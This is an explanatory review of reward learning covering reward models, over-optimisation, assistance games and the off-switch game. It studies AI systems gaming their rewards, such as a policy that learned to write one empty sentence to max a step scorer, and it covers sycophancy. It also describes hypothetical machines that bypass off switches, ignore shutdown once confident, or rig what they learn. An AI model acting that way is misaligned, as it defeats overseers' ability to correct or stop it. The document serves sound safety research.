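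Researchers can also build known biases into the behavioural model, but they have to identify the right bias, and assuming the wrong one can be worse than assuming none. For example, if an observer explains the graduate student's behaviour by hyperbolic discounting, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that then deletes the paper so the student can enjoy writing it again. Even when researchers identify the right bias, they must still choose how to model it. A hyperbolic discounter who doesn't foresee temptation walks past a small reward and stops there, while one who does foresee it takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid it.

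Another source of assumptions is what people say about each other's mistakes. People constantly judge that someone acted against their own interests, and they often agree with each other. The impossibility result applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions. A system could learn these assumptions from people's judgements, but only if it treats them as evidence about mistakes rather than as more behaviour to explain. The judgements also vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. In research on Allais's gambles, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

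An observer might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If she wants the money, she calls because her cards suggest that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob, she calls because his confident play suggests that he will probably win. The two calculations differ, so someone who could read her algorithm could tell which reward she has. That person would still have to assume that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and a human brain has no such labels.

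## What do reward models trained on human judgements learn, and what happens when they are optimised?

A *reward model* is a network trained to predict how people would rate or rank an output. Another system then trains on these predictions as its reward. Reward models are used for tasks where people can judge the result but no program can check it. For example, almost anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, even though few people can do one.

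### From comparisons to a score

The usual evidence is a comparison, in which a person looks at two outputs, A and B, and picks the better one. The network gives each output a score, $r_A$ and $r_B$, and developers fit it so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, also known as the Bradley-Terry model. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

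Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this approach practical for large neural networks. They wanted to train agents for tasks that people can recognise but can't demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with a very non-human body. People compared one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards that a network predicted for its steps. The agent trained on the network's current predictions while people judged its latest behaviour and the network learned from their answers. The formula allowed for a 10% chance that a person answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

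On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, agents learned substantially in most of the seven Atari games tested, but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Each task was run only once with human judges, so these results give little evidence of how reliably the method works.

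When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the agent's early play, and maximising that part led the agent to play in ways the comparisons didn't cover.

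### Training a language model on the score

For a language model, people compare two answers to the same prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the training loop that follows. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A frozen copy of the starting model supplies a penalty for drifting away from it. The objective is

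$$E[r(y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = E\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

$\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability. Both averages are over the trained model's answers. The *KL divergence* is 0 if the two models are identical and grows as their probabilities become more different. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

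The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and one scores 2.2 higher than the other. With a $\lambda$ of 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 90% of the time, and with a $\lambda$ of 0.5, about 99% of the time. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind people compared, where the score is most reliable.

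### Judges' choices are not the same as benefit

A reward model learns what judges choose, which can differ from what is good for people. Suppose answer A is worth 1 to nine people in ten but badly harms the tenth, to whom it is worth −10. Answer B is worth 0.9 to everyone. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 90% of comparisons, so its fitted score is higher than B's by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. But the average benefit of A is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, compared with 0.9 for B.

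More comparisons wouldn't fix this, because different values can produce the same choices. If A were worth 0.8 to the tenth person instead of −10, everyone's choices would stay the same, but A would be the better answer on average, at 0.98.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but hurts the students who need the money. The hidden context here is the judge's identity, but it could also be the instructions a judge received or a passing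 mood.

When all pairs of outputs are compared, the fitted score provably ranks them by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An output's Borda count is the probability that a judge prefers it to another output, averaged over the other outputs, so its score depends on which others are included. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, and if those were the only two answers, A would get the higher score. With C included, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B scores highest.

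Judges can exploit this rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A ranks first.

The fitted score ranks outputs by average benefit if hidden context acts like noise with the same distribution for every output. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone. They also point out that a rule that gives full weight to extreme preferences has its own dangers.

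Their experiment used a public dataset of conversations, with some comparisons about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, and counted how often the harmful reply scored higher than a safe one.

| Reward model's training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with judges on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
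| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row comes from a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, so it can represent disagreement between judges. Using a value near the bottom of the range almost halved the number of harmful replies that scored higher, but slightly reduced agreement on helpfulness. The researchers tested only the scores and didn't train a chatbot on them.

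The comparison formula also assumes that a judge can always rank two outputs, which is the completeness axiom again. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that researchers usually discard pairs that people call incomparable. If one drive is faster and the other safer, for example, a person's refusal to choose may reveal a real conflict between objectives. They propose recording such answers and fitting several scores per output, although this makes fitting harder.

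### When true quality turns down

*Over-optimisation* means training so hard on a proxy that true quality levels off or falls. Measuring it with people would require a very large number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these pairs to train proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

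They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, measured from its starting level, closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

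The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Past the peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. If the curves continue to hold, the gold score loses its entire gain at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning.

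For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, and Gao and colleagues used this value to calculate $d$. With illustrative coefficients of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gain in gold score peaks at 1.25 when the proxy chooses among about 1,400 answers, and falls to 1.16 when it chooses among 60,000. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with up to 60,000, so its fit beyond 1,000 was a prediction.

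Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range, so a proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it when answers become far too long. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose a proxy score is the true score plus noise, where the true score and the noise are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that the proxy scores 4 above average then has a true score 2 above average, on average. Half of the apparent gain is false, but true quality still rises with the proxy score.

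Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Penalising drift from the initial model had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend heavily on their settings.

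Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. If the coefficients stay the same in every round, splitting the distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d \ln k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight, so each extra round adds less.

The gold scorer is also a reward model, so it may share errors with the proxies. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what judges choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

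### What later experiments changed

Over-optimisation also happens with direct preference optimization and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence that quality peaks is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

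Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons $M$ limits the gain. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ \mathrm{KL})}.$$

A designer should therefore let the model's drift grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 1.4. The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted the researchers' experiments over this range well, but with the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. The judge was again a model, and the researchers selected or reweighted ready-made answers instead of training a policy.

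Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies with a KL penalty and found that the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. Even so, 41% to 66% of the final gain in the proxy score had no matching gain in the gold score. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the gold score was the average of two larger reward models.

The most useful part of their experiment compares two proxies, one built on a Qwen model and one on a Llama model. The researchers drew both training sets from the same pool of comparisons and matched the proxies' accuracy at 79.8% on held-out choices. They then asked the trained policies ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

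| Policy | Proxy it trained on | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting model) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (starting model) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and the Llama proxy gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look up an answer. Neither score involved checking facts. The two proxies would score equally well on a benchmark that counts correctly predicted choices, but training on them produced opposite faults.

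Reward models can also learn more specific faults. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. An overall measure of quality can hide a fault like this. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot training with a learned visual reward in which task success rose while one kind of failure also increased.

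Checking a sample of answers during training helps. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy's score with the gold score on a random share of answers, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy's score was much too high. They varied the share and the penalty but kept the product of the two constant. Checking 20% of answers with a mild penalty worked better than checking 2% with a severe one, which was barely better than no checking. The method requires a better scorer than the proxy, as the audits of verifiable rewards also did.

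### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The results of standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

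Optimising a reward model doesn't always increase sycophancy. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, answers that repeated a user's mistaken suggestion got about the same proxy score as answers that didn't, although their gold score was much lower. Because the proxies neither penalised nor rewarded agreement with a mistake, training left the models about as sycophantic as before. Training on users' ratings can increase sycophancy if users give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

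### A small error can cost a lot

A reward model can be accurate on average and still produce a very bad policy when optimised. Suppose the starting model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores that answer at +10 when its true value is −10. The reward model correctly scores every other answer at 0. The average error over the starting model's answers is 20/10,000 = 0.002, and a test on a few hundred of them would probably not include the harmful one. But a policy that maximises the score always gives the harmful answer, with a regret of 10.

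The KL penalty limits the damage only if it is strong enough. The formula for the best policy gives the harmful answer a share of 1.5% when $\lambda$ is 2, 69% when $\lambda$ is 1 and more than 99.99% when $\lambda$ is 0.5. A developer who doesn't know about the error can't tell which of these values is safe.

A related theorem by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, shows that a policy trained on the reward that best fits the comparisons can fail, whereas a pessimistic method succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant outputs well enough. Such a method lowers the scores of outputs on which there is little data. In the example, it would help only if the reward model's score for the harmful answer were highly uncertain.

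### Scoring the steps of a solution

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested several process reward models, which score mathematical solutions step by step. They trained a small language model on the 2024 AIME problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The Qwen scorer is designed to detect wrong steps, and that sentence contains none. These problems are very hard for a model of this size, so it had few correct solutions to learn from, but a good scorer would have kept the reward low when accuracy was low.

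To see what the Skywork scorer had rewarded, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained model's solutions scored 0.246. Style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but this doesn't show that the mathematics was correct.

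Tests on fixed solutions had been more reassuring. Rewording solutions barely changed the scores of the Qwen scorer or a larger Skywork scorer. The researchers also searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the strings they found raised the small Skywork scorer's average from 0.305 to 0.924. They had little effect on the larger Skywork scorer and slightly lowered the Qwen scorer's average. Yet the Qwen scorer failed completely when a language model trained on it, so developers have to try training on a scorer to find out whether it is safe to train on.

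### Rubrics and internal signals

A *rubric reward* splits quality into written criteria, and a language model judges how well an answer meets each one. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses a short rubric in a system that teaches a language model to correct its own false claims. The system rates each correction for readability and substance, then multiplies these ratings by a score for whether the correction fixes the claim.

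Multiplying the scores makes it harder for success on one criterion to compensate for failure on another. If an answer gets 1, 1 and 0 on the three criteria, its average is 0.67 but its product is 0. Anyone can read the criteria, which makes a rubric clearer than a single learned score. But a model still judges whether an answer is "readable", so a policy can learn to exploit that model's errors. The policy can also neglect anything the rubric leaves out.

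The third score came from small classifiers that read the original model's internal activations. Prasad and colleagues trained them to predict the grades given by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, so their scores are still a proxy for Gemini's. They cost about 90 times less to run. The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 points of this came from the trained model making fewer of them in the first place. The rest came from inserting corrections into its answers, which fixed false claims and made later ones less likely.

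### How learned scores compare with game scores

A Go score and a reward model's output are both single numbers that a program can compute, but they differ in almost every other way that matters to a designer.

| | Score in Go | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | A few written rules | Millions or billions of network weights |
| Exactness | The number is the result of the game | The number is an estimate of what judges would choose |
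| Coverage | Every finished game, but only Go | Any output, but reliable only for outputs like those in the comparisons |
| Stability under pressure | Stays correct however strong the player becomes | True quality can level off or fall as training continues |

A reward model isn't transparent in this report's sense, even though anyone with a copy can compute the score. Its weights aren't written as a rule that a person could compare with the intended objective. Developers have to experiment to find out what it rewards, as Wang and colleagues did when they removed headings and lists from answers and scored them again. For the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the gain that the gold score didn't support.

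Reward models are worth using despite these weaknesses because they can score essays, advice or backflips, for which nobody has written anything like the rules of Go. But a reward model also gives precise-looking scores to outputs unlike any that people have judged, and optimisation tends to find the ones it overrates. It therefore needs fresh judgements as the policy changes, whereas AlphaZero could keep training on the same rules of chess.

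## Can a machine act well while it is unsure of the reward?

Training a policy on a reward model optimizes it for the model's score, even where that score is little more than a guess. In *value learning*, the machine instead keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards, uses what people do and say as evidence about which one is right, and takes all the plausible ones into account when it acts.

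Daniel Dewey proposed an agent of this kind in 2011. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent considers every possible future history $h$ of its observations and actions, and chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h).$$

Here $P(h \mid \pi)$ is the probability that the policy leads to history $h$, and $R(h)$ is the return of that history under reward $R$. $P(R \mid h)$ is the probability the agent would give to $R$ *after* that history. The formula therefore accounts for what the agent will learn along the way.

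Uncertainty about the reward doesn't change the agent's choice if it can't learn anything more. Suppose the agent in the corridor thinks it equally likely that the prizes are 3 on the right and 1 on the left, or the other way round. Each prize is then worth 2 on average, so going left returns 2 and going right returns 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. The agent should go left, just as it would if it were certain that both prizes were worth 2. But if it can spend one step asking the designer, it can then go to the larger prize, which returns 2.43 on the right or 3 on the left. The average is 2.715, or 2.44 after discounting for the step spent asking, which is more than the 2 it would get by going left without asking.

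### A game with a shared payoff

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models value learning as a game between a human and a robot. It describes two problems with inferring a person's reward and giving it to a machine. First, a robot that watches someone's morning routine would learn to get coffee for itself, when it should learn to bring coffee to the person. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching, teaches the robot poorly.

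The game starts with a randomly chosen state of the world and *reward parameter* $\theta$, which describes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot knows only how likely each value was. At every step, both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on $\theta$. The human therefore benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, although the rules don't directly reward teaching or learning. Researchers now usually call such games *assistance games*.

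Planning for two players with different information is usually extremely hard. In this game, $\theta$ is the only private information, so the problem reduces to one for a single planner. The robot can play its part in an optimal pair of policies by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$. This smaller problem is still hard when there are many possible rewards.

### Why teaching can beat expert behaviour

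In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour would infer that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the human values both about equally and makes 50 of each. The total is then 1 + 50 = 51. The human gives up 0.02 to raise the robot's contribution by 4.1.

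Making two staples yields a total of $92(1-\theta)$, while making one of each yields 51. One of each is therefore better when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration on a simulated grid, using 500 random rewards. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching demonstrator also visited other good areas, and the robot's regret was lower. But the demonstrators were programs, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can program people to follow their half of an optimal pair of policies.

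A robot that doesn't expect to be taught can miss what people are trying to tell it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cook who waits because picking up any ingredient would be more likely than waiting to confuse the robot about the recipe. Waiting would make no sense for someone cooking alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit on robots that assume people act as would be optimal if they were working alone. If an action is optimal under two goals, seeing it can't make the robot certain which goal is the true one, however rational the person is. If it is the only optimal action under both goals, the robot's probabilities don't change.

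### A written reward as evidence

A reward that someone wrote by hand is also evidence about what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on dirt and grass, and her reward doesn't mention lava because she never thought of it.

Their method assumes that Alice's reward works well in the environment she had in mind, $\tilde M$. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward she wrote and $r^*$ the one she intended. The probability that she writes $\tilde r$ is

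$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto e^{\beta\, E[r^*(\xi)]},$$

where $\xi$ is the path a robot would take in $\tilde M$ if it were trained on $\tilde r$. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with the written reward as Alice's choice. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward. Since $\tilde M$ contains no lava, a reward that penalises lava explains what Alice wrote just as well as one that ignores it.

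The robot also needs a cautious way to use these probabilities. Suppose a direct route across one square of lava returns 5 plus the value of the lava, and a detour returns 4. If the lava's value is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, the direct route returns 5 on average, so a robot that maximises its average return takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot maximise its return under the worst plausible reward. The direct route then returns −5, so the robot takes the detour.

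The experiments used small maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, the robot had a label for each kind of terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed during training, but on lava one gave the reading for grass and the other gave the reading for the target. The robot reliably avoided lava in these simple versions, while a robot that took Alice's reward literally could drive into it.

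In a harder version, the cautious robot had no label for lava, only 50 sensor readings for each square. It still mostly avoided lava when Alice's reward was based directly on these readings. Both robots did worse when her reward was based on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and the target. The literal robot could drive into lava that the classifier had mistaken for the target. The cautious robot found it harder to infer the intended reward, because it considered only weighted sums of the sensor readings, and the classifier's labels don't depend on the readings so simply.

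A robot that assumes the worst about anything new will also avoid new things that are good, such as a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer instead. They tested their method with simulated designers. The method requires the intended reward to be a weighted sum of features the robot can measure, and the robot must know which situations the designer considered.

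### The off-switch game

A machine that is unsure of its reward can have a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +2 to the human with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. The human knows which, but the robot doesn't. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who never makes mistakes, the human allows the action only when it is worth +2, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average.

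Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a faultless human is never worse for the robot than acting without waiting or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. If the human switches the robot off, the action must have been harmful, so a robot trying to benefit the human loses nothing.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Deferring is then worth

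$$0.7 \times 2(1-e) - 0.3 \times 3e = 1.4 - 2.3e.$$

Deferring is worth more than 0.5 as long as $e$ is below about 0.39. At an error rate of 0.5, the human's decision is no better than a coin toss and deferring is worth only 0.25, so the robot has little reason to preserve its off switch.

If the robot is certain that the action is worth 2, deferring is worth $2(1-e)$. This is the same as the value of acting if the human never makes mistakes, and less if the human sometimes does, so the robot gains nothing by deferring.

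An equal error rate for good and bad actions is a simplification, since people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a Boltzmann-rational human, with a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The advantage of deferring over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'] - |\mu|\, P(C).$$

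Here $\pi'$ measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and $P(C)$ is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is more attractive when the robot is less certain and the human's decisions depend more on the action's true value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

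A machine shouldn't always defer to people. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't make a machine safe just by making it as uncertain as possible, because a machine that is less confident than its evidence justifies will be less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this loss of usefulness grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

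### When the possible rewards are wrong

These results assume that the machine's probabilities are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when they aren't. A *corrigible* system cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", a definition that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes from Soares and colleagues.

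In Carey's example, $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the human says about $\theta$. It ignores an order to shut down for the same reason.

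The error and a $\theta$ of 1 occur together 5% of the time and cause a loss of 50, which reduces the average result by 2.5. The human can gain at most 2 in the other cases, so the average is negative whatever orders they give.

Carey then added a hard-coded rule that the machine must obey a shutdown order. The human can now order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys. This strategy earns 1 when the machine works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty machine will bypass the off switch if it can, because shutdown would prevent it from collecting the 54 it expects.

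Rewarding the machine for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, the machine shuts down even when it is working properly. Another option is to give it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing past the switch. It then has no reason to bypass the switch if doing so would reduce its reward, but it will bypass the switch for any small benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

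Carey chose the numbers to produce a failure, so they can't be used to estimate how often one would occur. They do show that the off-switch theorem does not protect against errors in the machine's model of the reward. One proposal is for the machine to follow orders at first while checking how well its model predicts them. Carey replies that this check catches only some kinds of error, and recommends looking for designs in which shutdown depends on one small, verified component rather than on a flawless model.

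### When the machine has learned all it can

Even a machine with a sound model has less reason to defer as it learns. In the off-switch example, let $p$ be the probability the machine gives to the action being harmful. Deferring is better than acting if

$$3p(1-e) > 2(1-p)e.$$

The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost when the human mistakenly blocks a good action.

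| Probability that the action is harmful | Deferring is better if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 30% | 39% |
| 5% | 7.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% |

A machine may refuse to let people shut it down even when they know more about its true goal than it does. It may do better by studying them until it has learned everything they could tell it, and then ignoring the order to shut down. This is the problem of *fully updated deference*, which *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes as an objection from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the approach of CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley.

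The objection is most serious if the machine is uncertain about the wrong things. In an example from the same essay, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. The AI could learn the colour by asking people, but no answer would make it reconsider making paperclips.

Defenders of value learning reply that a machine that has learned what people want should stop deferring. If the machine's 0.1% estimate is correct and the human errs 5% of the time, acting is worth about 2.00 and deferring 1.90. On this view, the objection is about whether the machine will learn the right reward, a problem any approach has to solve.

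This reply is correct about the ideal case, but people want an off switch mainly for the other cases. They can't easily tell a machine that is rightly confident from one that started with a bad list of possible rewards. Many rewards also fit the same behaviour, and a wrong model of human error can make a machine confident in the wrong one. Uncertainty can make a machine accept correction while it is still learning, but this protection is weakest when the machine has become confident by mistake.

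### When the machine can steer what it learns

Dewey's formula scores each future by the probabilities the agent would assign to the possible rewards at the end of it, so it also gives the agent credit for ending up with a reward that is easy to satisfy. Armstrong (2015) discussed this problem in *Motivated Value Selection*.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The return is 10 if the child's reward is for being a banker, but only 1 if it is for being a doctor, because banking is easier. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose a reward by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking the mother lowers the return by 1 under both rewards, the child will ask her, because the return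 is then 9, compared with 1 for asking the father.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent can't change what it will learn on average. Let $e(h)$ be the average of the possible rewards after a complete history $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any earlier point $h_m$,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. For example, if each parent is equally likely to give either answer, the child expects the same mixture of rewards from both.

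An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The reward for a white win and the reward for a black win still each have a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

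The stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that facts about the environment determine which reward is right and the agent only discovers them. This holds for the child if the parents are certain to agree, and for an assistance game, where $\theta$ is fixed before either player acts, as long as the robot correctly models how its own actions affect what people do and say.

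Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of the career problem. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask them. Without an answer, it gave each career a probability of one half, so it calculated a reward of 4.9 for taking the banker's money. Under the correct reward, the doctor's, it got −0.1.

The proposed remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened without the agent's interference. For example, designers could tell a machine to maximise the reward they would have written down in an hour's time if they had never turned it on. The machine could still forge a note, but the forgery would be no evidence of what they would have written. In the grid, an agent that used the mother's hypothetical answer went straight for the doctor's stethoscope and got 0.9.

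Designers would have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely before starting the machine. Armstrong and colleagues also note that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The ability to correct the machine's goal later is valuable if the original definition is wrong, but it also gives the machine an opportunity to influence the correction.

### Building a house without the plans

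Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, and only the human can see the plans. Each block correctly placed or removed adds 1 to the reward, and each mistake subtracts 1.

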